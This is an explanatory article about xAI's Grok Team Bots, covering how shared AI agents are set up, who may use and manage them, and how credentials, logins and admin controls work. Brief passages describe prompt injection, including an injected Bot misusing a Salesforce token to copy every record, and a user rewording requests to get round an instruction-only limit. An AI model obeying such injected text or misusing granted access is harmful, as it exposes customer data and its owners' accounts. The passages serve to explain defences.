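# Grok Team Bots: how a shared AI agent handles memory, permissions and learning across a team

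## What a Team Bot is and how it came about

At xAI, the company that makes the Grok AI models, a small data science team gets more questions from colleagues than it can answer. Many are straightforward, but answering them correctly still takes someone who knows the data and its limits. The team therefore built Data Bot, which colleagues can message in, for instance, a channel on the workplace chat service Slack. Data Bot queries the company's data warehouse, runs the analysis and returns the result in the form the colleague prefers. Xu (2026) explains in *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* that this appeals to the data team because it maintains one set of skills, and every improvement reaches everyone who asks.

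Data Bot is a Team Bot, an AI agent that one person sets up with files, apps and instructions and then shares so that a whole team uses the same agent. An agent is a language model that can carry out tasks by using a computer and other software, rather than only writing replies as a plain chatbot does. Team Bots are part of Grok Bot, a product that xAI opened to paying customers in August 2026. The company published under the name SpaceXAI that month and under SpaceXSI by November, though many people still call it xAI.

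A Team Bot remains one Bot, however many people use it. A Grok Bot user can also publish a template, which other people use to create their own Bots. According to SpaceXSI's documentation page *Create and manage Bots* (last updated 12 November 2026), the template includes the Bot's description, skills and routines, but not the owner's logins or past conversations. At xAI, individual sales reps first built their own Bots to research accounts and prepare for meetings, and the department then pooled the best of that work in Team Bots. Wang, Robertson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* that a rep who uses the shared version gets each improvement without updating anything.

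### The product underneath

SpaceXSI's August documentation, *Grok Bot*, defined a Bot as a single persistent, named agent. A user creates one by choosing a name and picture, then sending a first message that explains what the Bot should do, which sources it should use, and where it must stop and ask. The Bot keeps preferences, standing rules and a dated log of its work, so the user can return to the job a week later without explaining it again. Users mostly message the Bot from a computer or phone, but they can also call it or put several Bots in a group chat and let them pass work to one another.

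Each Bot works on a virtual machine in the cloud with a browser, a file system and a command line, so it can sign in to websites and click through them as a person would. This helps with the many business tools that lack a good programming interface. The Bot keeps working after the user closes their laptop, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot*.

The cloud belongs to Cursor, a company best known for its AI code editor. *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, Cursor's guide for administrators, explains that people use the desktop and phone apps only to chat, review and approve, while everything else runs on Cursor's machines. Each user gets a separate virtual machine with its own kernel and memory, which other users can't access. All of a user's Bots share that machine, so a file or login that one Bot has there is available to the rest. Team Bots complicate this arrangement because several people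 use one Bot.

Grok Bot selects its underlying AI model automatically, and it doesn't always use a Grok model. SpaceXSI says in its FAQ that some tasks go to Opus 5.5, from its rival Anthropic.

A connector is a link that lets a Bot act directly in an app such as Salesforce or GitHub; xAI also calls it a plugin or a connected app. A skill is a saved procedure that a Bot can repeat, often after a user has walked it through the steps once. A routine is a task that a Bot runs on a schedule or in response to an event. One example, from SpaceXSI's 7 November overview *Grok Bot*, is a Bot that reads the coming week's calendar every Sunday evening and sends its user a plan for Monday. Prompt injection happens when an agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly follows it as an instruction. An attacker has many chances to try this on a Bot that sorts incoming email overnight with access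 to its owner's logins.

### What goes into a Team Bot

SpaceXSI's launch post, *Team Bots* (2026), lists four ingredients of a Team Bot. Context is the files, instructions and skills the Bot works from, such as a brand guide or internal documentation. Plugins let it work in the team's applications, and either each person connects an account or someone configures the connection for the whole team. Credentials, such as keys, give the Bot access to outside services that have no plugin. Memories are what the Bot retains from its work to improve at its role.

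A Bot's memory accumulates through use, whereas people add its files, plugins and credentials deliberately, and a careful owner could list them all. The Bot decides what is worth remembering without asking first. As of the November documentation, however, the owner or a Manager who helps run the Bot approves lessons from teammates that are meant for the whole team.

xAI's own Team Bots suggest what jobs it has in mind for the product. Its sales team has three. Account Intel Bot finds prospects, prepares reps for customer conversations and keeps Salesforce up to date; Quote Bot drafts pricing proposals and order forms; Deal Bot helps staff review non-standard terms. Accounting has five, which handle work from setting up customer accounts to collecting payment. They appear on the department's organisation chart, where Billing Bot, for example, reports to the billing lead. Bains, Smerdon and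 Jenks (2026), in *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot*, credit them with letting the department take on more work without hiring at the same rate. All of this information comes from employees of xAI, which sells the product, so it is good evidence of what the company wants Team Bots for but much weaker evidence of what another firm would gain from them.

### From prototype to version 1.0

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, which explains the name SpaceXAI. Cursor joined the same business through an acquisition. By 22 September, SpaceXSI (2026) was describing a single customer support operation for itself and Cursor.

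It is not entirely clear who built Grok Bot. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), describes an internal prototype that became popular among the company's staff, with teams making Bots for sales, marketing, office operations and bug fixes. Tsai (2026), in *Grok Bot*, quotes a user, Kun Chen, who was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team had built it and that it took the Grok name after the acquisition. This is a guess, but some evidence supports it. The download button on xAI's launch pages fetches the app from Cursor's servers, customers sign in through Cursor, and Cursor published its own announcement of the beta, also titled *Introducing Grok Bot*. None of this rules out a joint effort.

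The beta opened on 11 August 2026 only to subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy (the top individual Grok plan), Cursor Ultra and the Premium tier of Cursor Teams. Ten days later, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced the addition of SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining Cursor Teams plans. Large companies got access on 4 September, the date of GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026), which describes new controls over access, networks and auditing. Team Bots followed on 28 September.

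The Chinese technology site TMTPost describes further changes in October in its article about version 1.0, *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*. On 2 October, a user's main Bot became able to spot tasks and offer to take them on. On 11 October, Bots got email addresses and could make purchases that their users had authorised. Pages, a tool for people and Bots to edit reports and dashboards together, arrived on 22 October.

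The two available accounts place the release of version 1.0 in the first half of November but disagree on the day. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) is dated 2 November, while TMTPost reported on 12 November that 1.0 had come out early that morning. TMTPost is not wholly reliable on dates, since it puts the launch of Team Bots on 26 September, two days before xAI does. But a journalist covering a launch on the day is unlikely to be wrong by ten days, and the announcement may have been posted or dated before the software reached everyone.

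xAI claims three major improvements for 1.0. The first is what it calls "multiplayer" Bots: an owner can share a Team Bot with specific people or groups, and Bots can join Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. Bots are also supposed to be proactive, which means noticing unfinished work, offering to do it, and bringing in a person when a decision needs judgment. Finally, xAI describes them as more capable: faster and more reliable in the browser, better at documents and presentations, and cheaper to run.

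TMTPost notes that many of the core abilities had already appeared during the beta, and says 1.0 added video meetings, Microsoft Teams, shared app logins and the review of what a Bot learns for the team. It adds that xAI had published no overall success rates or comparisons of speed or resource use. According to TMTPost, it is mainly the primary Bot, which a user chooses as the main point of contact, that offers to take on tasks. Under the November documentation, a Team Bot cannot be the primary Bot. Team Bots do show some initiative in Slack, where Xu describes Data Bot contributing proactively to ongoing work.

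New versions of Grok Bot have kept coming out. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) records that by 29 November it had reached version 1.3.0, which added handoffs between agents in Slack. Any description of a particular setting therefore needs a date.

### Who can get one

Since 12 October xAI has sold Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the premium features of the social network X together as The X Subscription. SpaceXSI's *Pricing* gives the individual prices, and Cursor's *Plans and billing* sets out which plans include Grok Bot. Team Bots are available more narrowly. TMTPost reports that only team and enterprise customers can use them, and that an individual does not get them even on the $200 plan. Cursor's guide for administrators fits with this, since it places the controls for managing Team Bots on both the Teams and the Enterprise plan. As of early December 2026 the position looks like this:

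| Plan | Price per month | Grok Bot | Team Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free or Plus, individual | $0 or $8 | No | No |
| Premium, Super or Ultra, individual | $30, $100 or $200 | Yes | No |
| Premium, Super or Ultra, team seat | $30, $100 or $200 per member | Yes | Yes |
| Older Cursor Teams plan | Depends on the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor Enterprise | By negotiation | Once an admin turns it on | Once an admin turns on Grok Bot |

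Some older individual plans from Cursor and Grok also include Grok Bot. Every member of a Cursor Teams plan has it from the start, and administrators cannot turn it off. The exceptions are teams on an old request-based plan or on Cursor's legacy privacy mode, which does not allow the cloud storage Grok Bot depends on.

Users can spend more than the monthly price. On The X Subscription, that price covers a weekly pool of usage shared across Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps, and further work is charged to prepaid credit. When a member talks to a Team Bot privately, the work counts against that member's own usage. Costs can rise quickly when Bots message each other. TMTPost describes a Reddit user on the Ultra plan who set up 21 personal Bots as a mock company, including one for cost control. The user spent about $180 beyond the subscription in a single day and could not work out which Bots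 were responsible, but suspected that much of the money went on Bots messaging each other and rereading the company rules.

### What sharing changes

With a personal Bot, the same person gives the orders, owns the accounts and has sole control of the memory. When a team shares a Bot, these roles no longer all belong to one person, so the designers have to decide who can give it orders, whose accounts it uses and who controls its memory.

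Someone must decide who may use the Bot, since everyone on the list can reach anything its owner has loaded into it, from an internal document to a paid service. The team must also settle whose authority the Bot acts with. A member who asks for a change in Salesforce might expect the Bot to use their own account and permissions, but a team can also set up one connection for everybody. According to SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate*, last updated on 12 November, a personal Bot in a Slack channel thread cannot hand work to other Bots, because the thread is shared and the Bot is not acting for any particular person. A Team Bot can hand work over in the same thread because it acts for whichever teammate mentioned it.

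The hardest thing to settle is what a Team Bot passes from one user to another. In September xAI promised that each person's conversations with a Team Bot would stay private. In November it advertised Bots that "learn from everyone they work with". To keep both promises, a Bot would have to apply what it learns in one person's private conversations to its work with others without revealing those conversations.

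## Building a Bot for a team and deciding who may use it

A person who has built a useful Bot first has to choose between sharing the Bot itself and publishing a template for colleagues to copy. In early September, before Team Bots existed, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) described templates as the way to give a colleague a Bot that works well.

### Sharing the Bot or publishing a template

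The table follows SpaceXSI's documentation of 12 November, except for the entry on routines in a shared Bot, which rests on an October version.

| What colleagues get | From a template | From a shared Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Description and skills | Their own copy | The same ones everyone uses |
| Routines | Their own copy | None; each person sets up their own |
| Source files | Not among the listed contents | Available in every member's chat |
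| The owner's logins | No | No, unless an admin allows shared logins |
| The owner's past conversations | No | No |
| Later improvements | The owner can update the template, but existing copies may not change | Everyone gets them at once |

Templates and shared Bots handle routines differently, which may surprise an owner. A sales manager who wants every rep to start the week with the same briefing can include that routine in a template, but people who use a shared Bot have to set it up themselves. A member's routine runs on that member's behalf and reports in that member's chat, and nobody else can see or change it, according to xAI's documentation of 2 October, quoted in Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026).

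The main reason to share the Bot itself, rather than a template, is to share later improvements. The owner of a template can push changes to the published version, but SpaceXSI doesn't promise that these reach the Bots people have already made from it. Those Bots belong to other people, who may have taught them other things. Presumably anyone who wants the new version has to add it again and start with an empty memory.

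Templates can also leave out a personal Bot's lasting rules. Since xAI removed the written description from personal Bots, these rules are kept in the Bot's memory, which isn't on the list of what a template carries. The Bot builds the template itself and may or may not write the rules into the template's description. An owner who has told a Bot never to email customers without approval should check that the template's details include that rule before sending the link.

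That link is public by default, except on the Enterprise plan, where it starts out limited to the team. Anyone with a public link can read the Bot's description, skills and routines, so the owner has to remove API keys, internal addresses and customer data before sharing it. An admin can restrict templates to the team, and the restriction also covers templates that were already public.

A template suits people whose work will diverge, such as regional account managers who each have their own customers and rules. It is also the only option for a colleague on an individual plan or a client outside the company. A shared Bot is better when there is one right way to do the job and only a few people know it well. Xu's reason for making Data Bot a Team Bot is that a personal Bot depends on what its owner knows to teach it. However, a mistake in a shared Bot's setup also reaches everyone at once.

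### The build, step by step

An owner can create a Team Bot in the desktop app or share an existing personal Bot if it runs in the cloud. Most of the setup advice comes from Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, in a copy stored on 31 October, and applies to both personal and shared Bots.

The owner starts by giving the Bot a single role. Cursor recommends a separate Bot for any work that has its own goal, tools, working style, approval boundary or schedule. "Talent Scout" and "Expense Manager" are good roles, while "General Helper" gives the Bot too little guidance and makes what it learns hard to reuse. A narrow role is also important on a team because every app, secret and file the owner adds for one purpose is available to people who use the Bot for another.

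The owner or a Manager then writes the Bot's description under "About" in its details. Cursor's example describes a Bot responsible for a weekly review of customer accounts. It collects product usage and support signals, flags evidence that a customer may leave, and produces a watch list with links for the customer success team. It must never contact a customer or change an account without approval. In three sentences, the example covers the outcome, the sources, the form of the result and a limit. An owner can also give a Bot lasting rules in chat, but it may not be obvious whether such a rule will apply to everyone or only in the owner's conversations, so the description is the safer place for anything the whole team should rely on.

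The next step is to add source files. According to Digital Matters, the October documentation allowed text files of up to 256,000 characters each, or roughly 40,000 English words, which is ample for a brand guide or a discount policy. An uploaded list of prices or stock levels, however, goes out of date without anyone noticing. Cursor advises teams to keep changing facts in the system they come from and have the Bot look them up again before any important decision. It also helps to tell the Bot what each file is for. In one of Cursor's examples, the user supplies a signed policy and a month's transactions, then asks the Bot to check the transactions against the policy, cite the relevant section for every exception, and leave the original files unchanged.

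Skills should grow out of finished work. The recommended order is to do the task once, make it reliable, save the method as a skill, and only then automate it. A good skill covers:

- when to use it, and what inputs and access it needs
- the steps, and how to check the result
- what to return, and what requires approval

The owner can write a skill out or demonstrate the task in the browser for up to ten minutes while Grok Bot records the screen. Cursor was still rolling out the recording feature at the end of October. A recording captures where someone clicked but not why, so it produces a draft, and the owner has to add the decision rules and say what should happen when a step fails. A skill doesn't include access to anything, so the Bot may still need a connected app or a login to carry it out.

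The owner then decides what the Bot may do without asking. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* recommends starting with tasks where the Bot only reads and prepares material, reviewing the results, and adding approved actions or a routine later. Sending, publishing, buying and changing live systems should still require approval. A limit in the description is only an instruction to a language model, which may misread it or lose track of it. SpaceXSI's older advice, found in a copy stored on 22 October, was to put explicit safety boundaries in the description. The November version tells users to back those boundaries with approvals and rules for Auto-review, a separate model that checks risky actions.

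The last step is to give the Bot a real task with a clear end point. Cursor's starter prompt for sales asks a Bot to research the 25 accounts in one view of the customer database, score them, find up to three contacts at each, and draft messages to them. A reviewer can check the result against that request, which would be hard if the prompt had only asked for help with prospecting. For important work, Cursor suggests asking the Bot to separate what it found in source systems from what it assumed, and what it has already done from what is waiting for approval. Links and timestamps let a reviewer check the work. If the owner also sets up a routine, the "Test" button needs care, because a test run does real work and can change files.

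A successful run in the owner's chat is weak evidence that the Bot will work for anyone else, because the owner's chat uses the owner's computer and accounts, while a member's private chat usually uses the member's own. A Bot that updates Salesforce for a sales director may fail for a junior rep who doesn't have permission to edit the same records. A sensible owner would first share the Bot with one or two colleagues who have ordinary permissions, and widen access once it works for them.

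### How xAI's sales team divided the work

xAI's sales department built its Team Bots around roles that already existed in the organisation. Wang and colleagues report that the people who know each job best help build and maintain the Bot for it.

Account Intel Bot does the research and record-keeping around customer conversations, but reps still handle the conversations. When a customer wants a price, Quote Bot takes over, working with CPQ ("configure, price, quote") software, which sales teams use to work out what an order should cost. Deal Bot works with the Deal Desk, the team that handles contracts with unusual terms. Wang and colleagues say it helps that team review terms and approve deals, so staff still appear to make the decision.

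A single Sales Bot could have done all of this, but the three jobs need different tools and different experts, and a mistake in each has different consequences. With separate Bots, someone who only wants background on a prospect also doesn't get the pricing tools. The accounting department split its work similarly. Bains and colleagues describe a Provisioning Bot that checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts, and a Billing Bot that verifies contract details and generates invoices.

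Wang and colleagues say that the Bots let the department delegate larger parts of the deal cycle and keep people focused on customers and on decisions that need judgment. They give no figures for hours saved, errors in quotes or deals won. The Bots also create work that a smaller company would notice, because each one needs continuing attention from the people who know the job best, and those people usually have the least time to spare.

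### Who can see and change what

A shared Bot involves four roles. The owner created it, Managers help run it, members use it, and admins set Grok Bot policy for the whole team in the Cursor dashboard. The table combines the November documentation on creating Bots with SpaceXSI's administrator guide, *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, also dated 12 November.

| Role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
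| Owner | The Bot's setup and their own chats, but not other members' private chats | Name, picture, description, apps, secrets and files; who can use the Bot; which lessons from teammates it keeps for everyone |
| Manager | The same as the owner | Description, apps, secrets and files; which lessons from teammates it keeps for everyone; not the name or picture |
| Member | Their own private chats and the shared chats they belong to | Their own routines and connected accounts, but not the Bot's setup |
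| Admin | A list of every Bot on the team, with its owner and who can use it | Who can use each Team Bot, whose sidebar it appears in, who may share Bots, and whether a Bot continues to exist |

The Manager role is newer than Team Bots. Under the documentation of 2 October, only the owner could change a Team Bot's setup. By 19 October, Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* mentioned Managers who could edit the description, though Digital Matters still gave the earlier rule on 22 October. The role lets someone else correct a Bot while its owner is on holiday, which the earlier rule did not allow.

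SpaceXSI promises that each member's chat with a Team Bot is private, even from the owner and the Managers, but it doesn't mention admins. On the Enterprise plan, admins get an analytics page that groups Bot conversations by type of work and level of automation. A copy of SpaceXSI's guide *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* stored on 23 October also describes an optional export of the text of prompts and replies. The November version no longer lists that export, so its current status is unclear. Members would be wise to assume only that their chats are private from colleagues, and to ask their employer what admins can see.

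### Choosing the audience

An owner can share a Team Bot with everyone on the team or only with certain people or groups. SpaceXSI presented the narrower options as an improvement when it announced version 1.0 on 2 November, but a copy of Cursor's administrator guide saved on 20 October already described them, so some teams probably had them earlier.

Giving access to named individuals makes sense for a trial or for a Bot that holds sensitive files, but groups are easier to maintain. Enterprise customers can sync groups with the company's staff directory, so when someone moves from sales to finance, their access to the sales Bots can change automatically.

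Admins can override the owner's choice. The Manage Bots page shows who can use each Team Bot, and an admin can click the entry to change it. The same page has an "Auto-add" setting that puts a Bot in the sidebar of the whole team or of particular groups. The setting works only for groups that can already use the Bot. Members can't hide a Bot added this way, so adding many to everyone's sidebar will probably annoy people.

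Admins can also delete any Bot on the team, including a colleague's personal Bot. According to SpaceXSI's guide, an unshared Bot appears in the list as "Not shared", and an admin can delete it but can't open it. This keeps the Bot's contents private, but it also means the admin can't check what they are deleting. Deletion is permanent. It erases the Bot's conversations, memory, routines and attachments, along with facts it had saved for its owner's other Bots, and removes its Slack app for everyone. Files and logins the Bot left on a computer may remain there, so deleting a Bot that handled something it shouldn't have may not remove everything. If the only problem is that too many people can use a Team Bot, an admin can restrict access to its owner and leave everything else in place.

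### What happens if nobody changes the settings

By default, any member of a team may share a Bot with the rest of it. The only other option for this setting, called "Bot sharing", is "Admins only". The default lets people who know a job build a Bot for it without waiting for permission, which is how xAI's sales reps started with their personal Bots. It also lets a new employee load a Bot with a customer list and a key to a paid service, then quickly offer both to the whole company. SpaceXSI recommends "Admins only" for teams that want to review Team Bots before colleagues use them.

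The restriction has a drawback, because the people who understand a job best are rarely admins. An admin can get around this by creating and sharing the Bot, then making the expert its Manager. The expert can then keep the description, files and apps up to date, and needs the admin only to rename the Bot or change its picture.

The "Slack Workspace Access" setting, also on by default, lets people in the company's Slack workspace use certain Team Bots there even if they aren't on the Cursor team and have no linked account. It covers Bots shared with a whole organisation (a customer account that can contain several teams). It also covers Bots shared with a whole team, if that team is the only one in its organisation or doesn't belong to one. Slack guests never get this access, nor do people in Slack Connect channels, which link a company's workspace to those of other firms.

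Suppose a human resources department of 20 people has its own Cursor team, outside any larger organisation. It builds a Bot to answer questions about pay, adds a file of salary bands, brings the Bot into Slack and shares it with "everyone on the team". If the company's Slack workspace has 500 full members, the other 480 can also ask the Bot questions, and the replies count against the department's usage, even though "everyone on the team" would usually mean only the department's 20 people.

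An admin can prevent this by turning the setting off. In an organisation, only an organisation admin can do so, and the change applies to all teams. More simply, the owner can share the pay Bot with a group that contains the same 20 people. This should keep everyone else out, because the setting applies only to Bots shared with a whole team or organisation. xAI was still rolling the setting out in mid-November, so some admins may not have had it in their dashboard yet.

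By default, a Manager can't offer a personal app login to everyone who uses a Bot until an admin turns on "Allow Shared Logins".

### Controls that arrived after launch

Successive copies of the administrators' guide show that several of these controls came well after Team Bots did. The copy of SpaceXSI's guide stored on 23 October has a control over public templates but none over Team Bots, although it links to a page about them. Cursor's copy, stored on 20 October, already has a page called "Manage Team Bots", where admins could change access, add Bots to sidebars and delete Team Bots, so the two versions were evidently not updated together. By 31 October Cursor had renamed the page "Manage Shared Bots" and added a team icon and a control over who can share Pages.

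Bot sharing, Slack Workspace Access and Allow Shared Logins first appear in SpaceXSI's 12 November version of the guide. That version renames the page again, to "Manage Bots", and extends it from Team Bots to every Bot on the team, so an admin's power to delete a colleague's personal Bot there is also new. It also adds controls for Microsoft Teams and for Bots in video meetings. Enterprise customers can now have any Bot deleted automatically if nobody messages it for a set period of 60 to 365 days, and the owner gets an email 30 days before deletion.

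Documentation can lag behind software, so some of these settings may have reached customers a little before the guide mentioned them. Still, it seems that for at least the first month admins had no setting to stop members from sharing a Bot, and could at most narrow its audience or delete it afterward. Bots that members have already shared stay shared when an admin switches to "Admins only", so a team that tightens the rule now still has to check the list in Manage Bots for what people shared in October.

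## Whose computer, accounts and secrets the Bot uses

If a sales rep asked a Team Bot the same question in a private chat and then in a Slack channel, the Bot would do the work on two different machines, possibly with different accounts. Permission to use the Bot therefore doesn't determine what it can reach during a task.

### The same Bot in four places

The table follows SpaceXSI's guide for administrators, dated 12 November 2026. "Not specified" means that SpaceXSI doesn't settle the point there.

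| Place | Computer that does the work | Accounts | Usage | Who can read the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat in the app | Usually the member's | The member's, after the Bot asks, plus whatever the owner or a Manager has added for everyone | The member's | The member, but not the owner or Managers |
| Slack direct message | Usually the member's | The same as in the app | The member's | The member, but not the owner or Managers |
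| Slack channel, thread or group chat | The Team Bot's own | Not specified, but probably whatever the owner or a Manager has added | The team's, for Slack users who aren't on the team; not specified for members | Everyone in the conversation |
| Video meeting | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The word "usually" is SpaceXSI's own. It also appears in SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, again without a list of exceptions.

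It isn't clear whether a Team Bot in a channel can use the accounts of the person who asks. Some evidence suggests that personal accounts stay out of shared chats. A user can claim an email address for their Bots to send from, but SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* rules out using it in Slack threads or in any chat where someone else is talking to the Bot. But when a Team Bot in a channel passes work to another Bot, SpaceXSI treats the Team Bot as acting for whoever mentioned it. A team can find out by having two people with different permissions ask for the same customer record in a channel, then checking which account the customer system logged. Everyone in the channel can read the answer, whichever account the Bot uses.

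A Team Bot replies in Slack under its own handle, but the Slack connector posts as the person who connected it, and only in channels where that person can post. A message that a Bot sends for a rep through the connector therefore looks as though the rep wrote it.

A Bot can join a Google Meet, Zoom or Microsoft Teams call, transcribe it and report back, but a Team Bot can do this only if its team allows meetings. The gaps in the last row of the table matter because calls often include customers or job candidates, who have no access to the Bot but whose words end up in its transcript. Before inviting a Team Bot to a client call, the host should try it on an internal one and see who receives the report.

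### What the separate computers protect

Each user's hosted computer runs in a virtual machine, which uses software called Firecracker and has its own kernel, the core program of an operating system. On an ordinary server, different people's programs often share one kernel, and a flaw in it can let one person's program reach another's data. On Grok Bot, an attacker who controlled one user's computer would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach another user's.

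Bots on the same machine have no comparable separation from one another. A user's Bots share command-line credentials and the browser's signed-in sessions, so if a rep signs in to an expenses website for one Bot, the others can use the site too. Each Bot gets its own screen so that several can work at once, but SpaceXSI warns that the screens are not security boundaries. It advises using a separate Cursor user for work that needs its own computer and credentials.

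One computer also serves every team a person belongs to. A consultant on two clients' teams could therefore have files from both on the same disk.

A Team Bot usually works on this same machine when a member chats with it privately. This keeps members' files separate, since a spreadsheet that the Bot downloads for one rep stays on that rep's computer. But it also lets a Bot with instructions written by a colleague work on a machine where the rep may already be signed in to email or payroll. SpaceXSI says that a teammate's Team Bot asks before it uses a member's accounts. It says this in a passage about connected apps, and doesn't say whether the Bot also asks before it opens a website where the browser is already signed in, or reads a file that a personal Bot saved. Members with sensitive material on their computers should sign out of websites and delete working files when they finish with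 them.

In shared chats, the Team Bot uses its own computer, so people in a channel don't get access to anyone's personal machine. But it appears to use one computer for all its channels, so a file it saves while working for a leadership channel may still be there when someone asks it a question in a general one.

Separate computers also don't separate access to outside services. If two members' Bots use the same Salesforce login, both can see the same Salesforce records, even though neither can open the other's files.

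Internet addresses are another weak way to tell users apart. Some companies let only certain addresses connect to their databases, and an IT department might add Grok Bot's addresses to the list. But a team's hosted computers normally share their outgoing addresses with other customers' computers, so SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* advises companies to treat the addresses as identifying Grok Bot traffic in general, not their own team's. A database that accepts connections from these addresses still needs a proper login.

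### Three ways to give a Bot access

A Bot starts with no access to the company's other software. Each member can connect their own account, the owner or a Manager can add an app or secret for everyone, and a Manager can share a personal login.

When a member connects their own account, the Bot can do only what that account already allows. If the member can view a Google Sheets file but not edit it, the Bot can't edit it either. Microsoft SharePoint can work this way too, if an admin sets it up with what Microsoft calls delegated permissions. Each member then signs in separately and sees only the sites their account can open. The main drawback is that every member has to sign in to each app the Bot needs, because admins can allow or block a connector but can't install it for members. Each member also needs an account in each app, which may cost the company money.

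A secret is often a key to a service that has no ready-made connector. When an owner or Manager adds a secret, it works in every teammate's chat, and the key's permissions determine what the Bot can do with it, no matter who asks. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, dated 23 November, tells owners to add only keys and files that they are happy for everyone with access to use. It also recommends service accounts with limited permissions. These accounts belong to software instead of a person, so a company can give them exactly the access a job needs.

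An app added for everyone still needs a login. SpaceXSI lets plugins rely on each person's own account, so when an owner adds Salesforce to a Team Bot, each colleague may still have to sign in before they can use it.

Enterprise customers also have a similarly named feature, Team Secrets, which lets an admin supply passwords and licence keys to the scripts that set up members' computers. Bots don't receive these values directly, but if a script writes one to disk, every Bot on that computer may be able to read it.

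Once an admin has turned on Allow Shared Logins, a Manager can share a personal login. The Bot then uses that login for "everyone who uses the Bot", both to look things up and to change them, though SpaceXSI explains little else about how these shared connectors work. Members' chats are private even from Managers, so the Manager can't read the conversations in which colleagues use the login. SpaceXSI recommends leaving the setting off unless a Team Bot should act through one Manager's account for everyone.

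The setting also needs care when used with Slack Workspace Access, which can open a Team Bot to people outside the Cursor team. Read literally, "Everyone who uses the Bot" includes them. In the earlier example of a department of 20 in a company with 500 Slack members, a Manager who meant to share a login with the department could share it with the whole company. SpaceXSI may have some further limit, but a team shouldn't rely on one without testing it.

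### Where credentials go

To connect an app, a member signs in on the provider's own page and approves the connection. The provider then uses the OAuth standard to issue a token, a string of characters that lets software act for the account without the password. Cursor keeps the token on its own servers and never puts it on the hosted computer. To look up a customer record, the Bot sends a request to Cursor's connector service, which uses the token to get the record and returns only the result to the model.

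Passwords need a different method, because someone has to type them into a website. A personal Bot can use Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and payment cards, but a Team Bot can't. A Bot can also use a connected password manager or ask the person to fill in a Secure Form. Grok Bot then enters the password on the page without showing it to the model. For a passkey or a company's single sign-on, the Bot hands control of the computer to the person. API keys go into a masked field that keeps them out of the chat transcript and hides them from the model.

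A model can still see some sensitive values. If a website emails a one-time code, a Bot can read it in a connected Gmail or Outlook account. In the Grok Bot app, a personal Bot can also see the number and security code of a card in Vault so it can type them at checkout.

Keeping credentials from the model prevents a prompt injection from making it reveal them. But the injection might still get the Bot to use the access those credentials give, for example to copy every record that a Salesforce token opens.

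### An invented example with 5,000 records

Suppose a company has ten sales reps and 5,000 customer records. Each rep may see the 500 records for their own customers, and no two reps share a customer. The sales director, who is also a Manager of the team's Bot, has a login that can see and edit all 5,000. The company has also created a service account, "sales-bot", that can read each customer's name and renewal date but nothing else.

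| How the Bot gets access | What each rep can reach through it | Whose name the customer system logs |
|---|---|---|
| Each rep connects their own account | Their own 500 records, with their usual editing rights | The rep's |
| The owner adds a key for "sales-bot" | Names and renewal dates in all 5,000 records, with no editing | "sales-bot" |
| The director shares a login | All 5,000 records in full, with the director's editing rights | The director's |

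The shared login gives each rep access to ten times as many records as before. An attacker who took over one rep's Grok Bot account would also have access to the whole customer list, instead of a tenth of it.

It also makes mistakes harder to trace. If a rep asks the Bot to close a customer's account and the Bot closes the wrong one, the customer system shows that the director did it. The director knows this is false but can't open the rep's private chat to find out what happened, and so has to ask the rep or check other records the company keeps.

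SpaceXSI states as a general principle that a Bot can never have more access than the person it belongs to, and that every action is traceable to a named member. The exception is connectors that a team manages, which may use a team or service account. The principle holds when reps use their own accounts. If they use the director's login, the customer system records the director's name instead of the rep's, and the rep gains access that the company never gave them.

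### The confused deputy

Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. It occurs when someone gets a program with more authority than they have to do something they couldn't do themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save debugging output under the name of a file in that directory that held the company's billing records. The compiler overwrote the records, which the user had no permission to change.

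In the sales example, the Bot is the deputy. A rep asks it to list every contract that comes up for renewal in March. The customer system checks whether the director may see those contracts and, because the director may, returns all of them. The rep may have meant only their own customers, so the Bot can show them other reps' contracts without anyone intending harm.

The owner could tell the Bot in its description to show reps only their own customers, but the limit would then depend on a language model following an instruction instead of the customer system enforcing a rule. The Bot would need to know who was asking and which customers were theirs, and apply the limit correctly every time. A rep could also keep rewording the request to try to get around it.

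A dedicated service account with narrow permissions is a much better solution. Anthropic gives similar advice to companies that connect other software to its model Claude in shared channels. It warns that anyone in a channel can use the connected credential through Claude, and it tells admins to create a separate account instead of connecting their own. Everyone still gets access to whatever the account can see, but someone has to decide what that should be, and the log no longer attributes the Bot's work to a person.

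Sharing a personal login can be reasonable when everyone who uses the Bot already has the same access. If the company made a Bot for three sales directors who could all see and edit the 5,000 records, a shared login wouldn't give any of them more access. The log would still show all three directors' work under one director's name.

The problem can also arise when a member has more authority than the Bot's owner. Suppose a junior analyst builds a Team Bot to prepare financial reports, and the finance director uses it in a private chat. The Bot follows the analyst's instructions but works with accounts the director has agreed to let it use. If the description tells it to save a copy of every report in a shared folder, it could put figures there that the analyst has no right to see. The director's main protection is that the Bot asks before using those accounts. But people who get such requests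 all day may approve them without much thought, so it would be sensible for someone senior to review the description before the finance team gets a Bot like this.

### Passing work to a member's own Bots

A Team Bot can also get help from a member's personal Bots, which have their own instructions and can use any app the member has connected. In Slack, a Team Bot acts for whoever mentioned it, so SpaceXSI lets it pass work only to that person's Bots.

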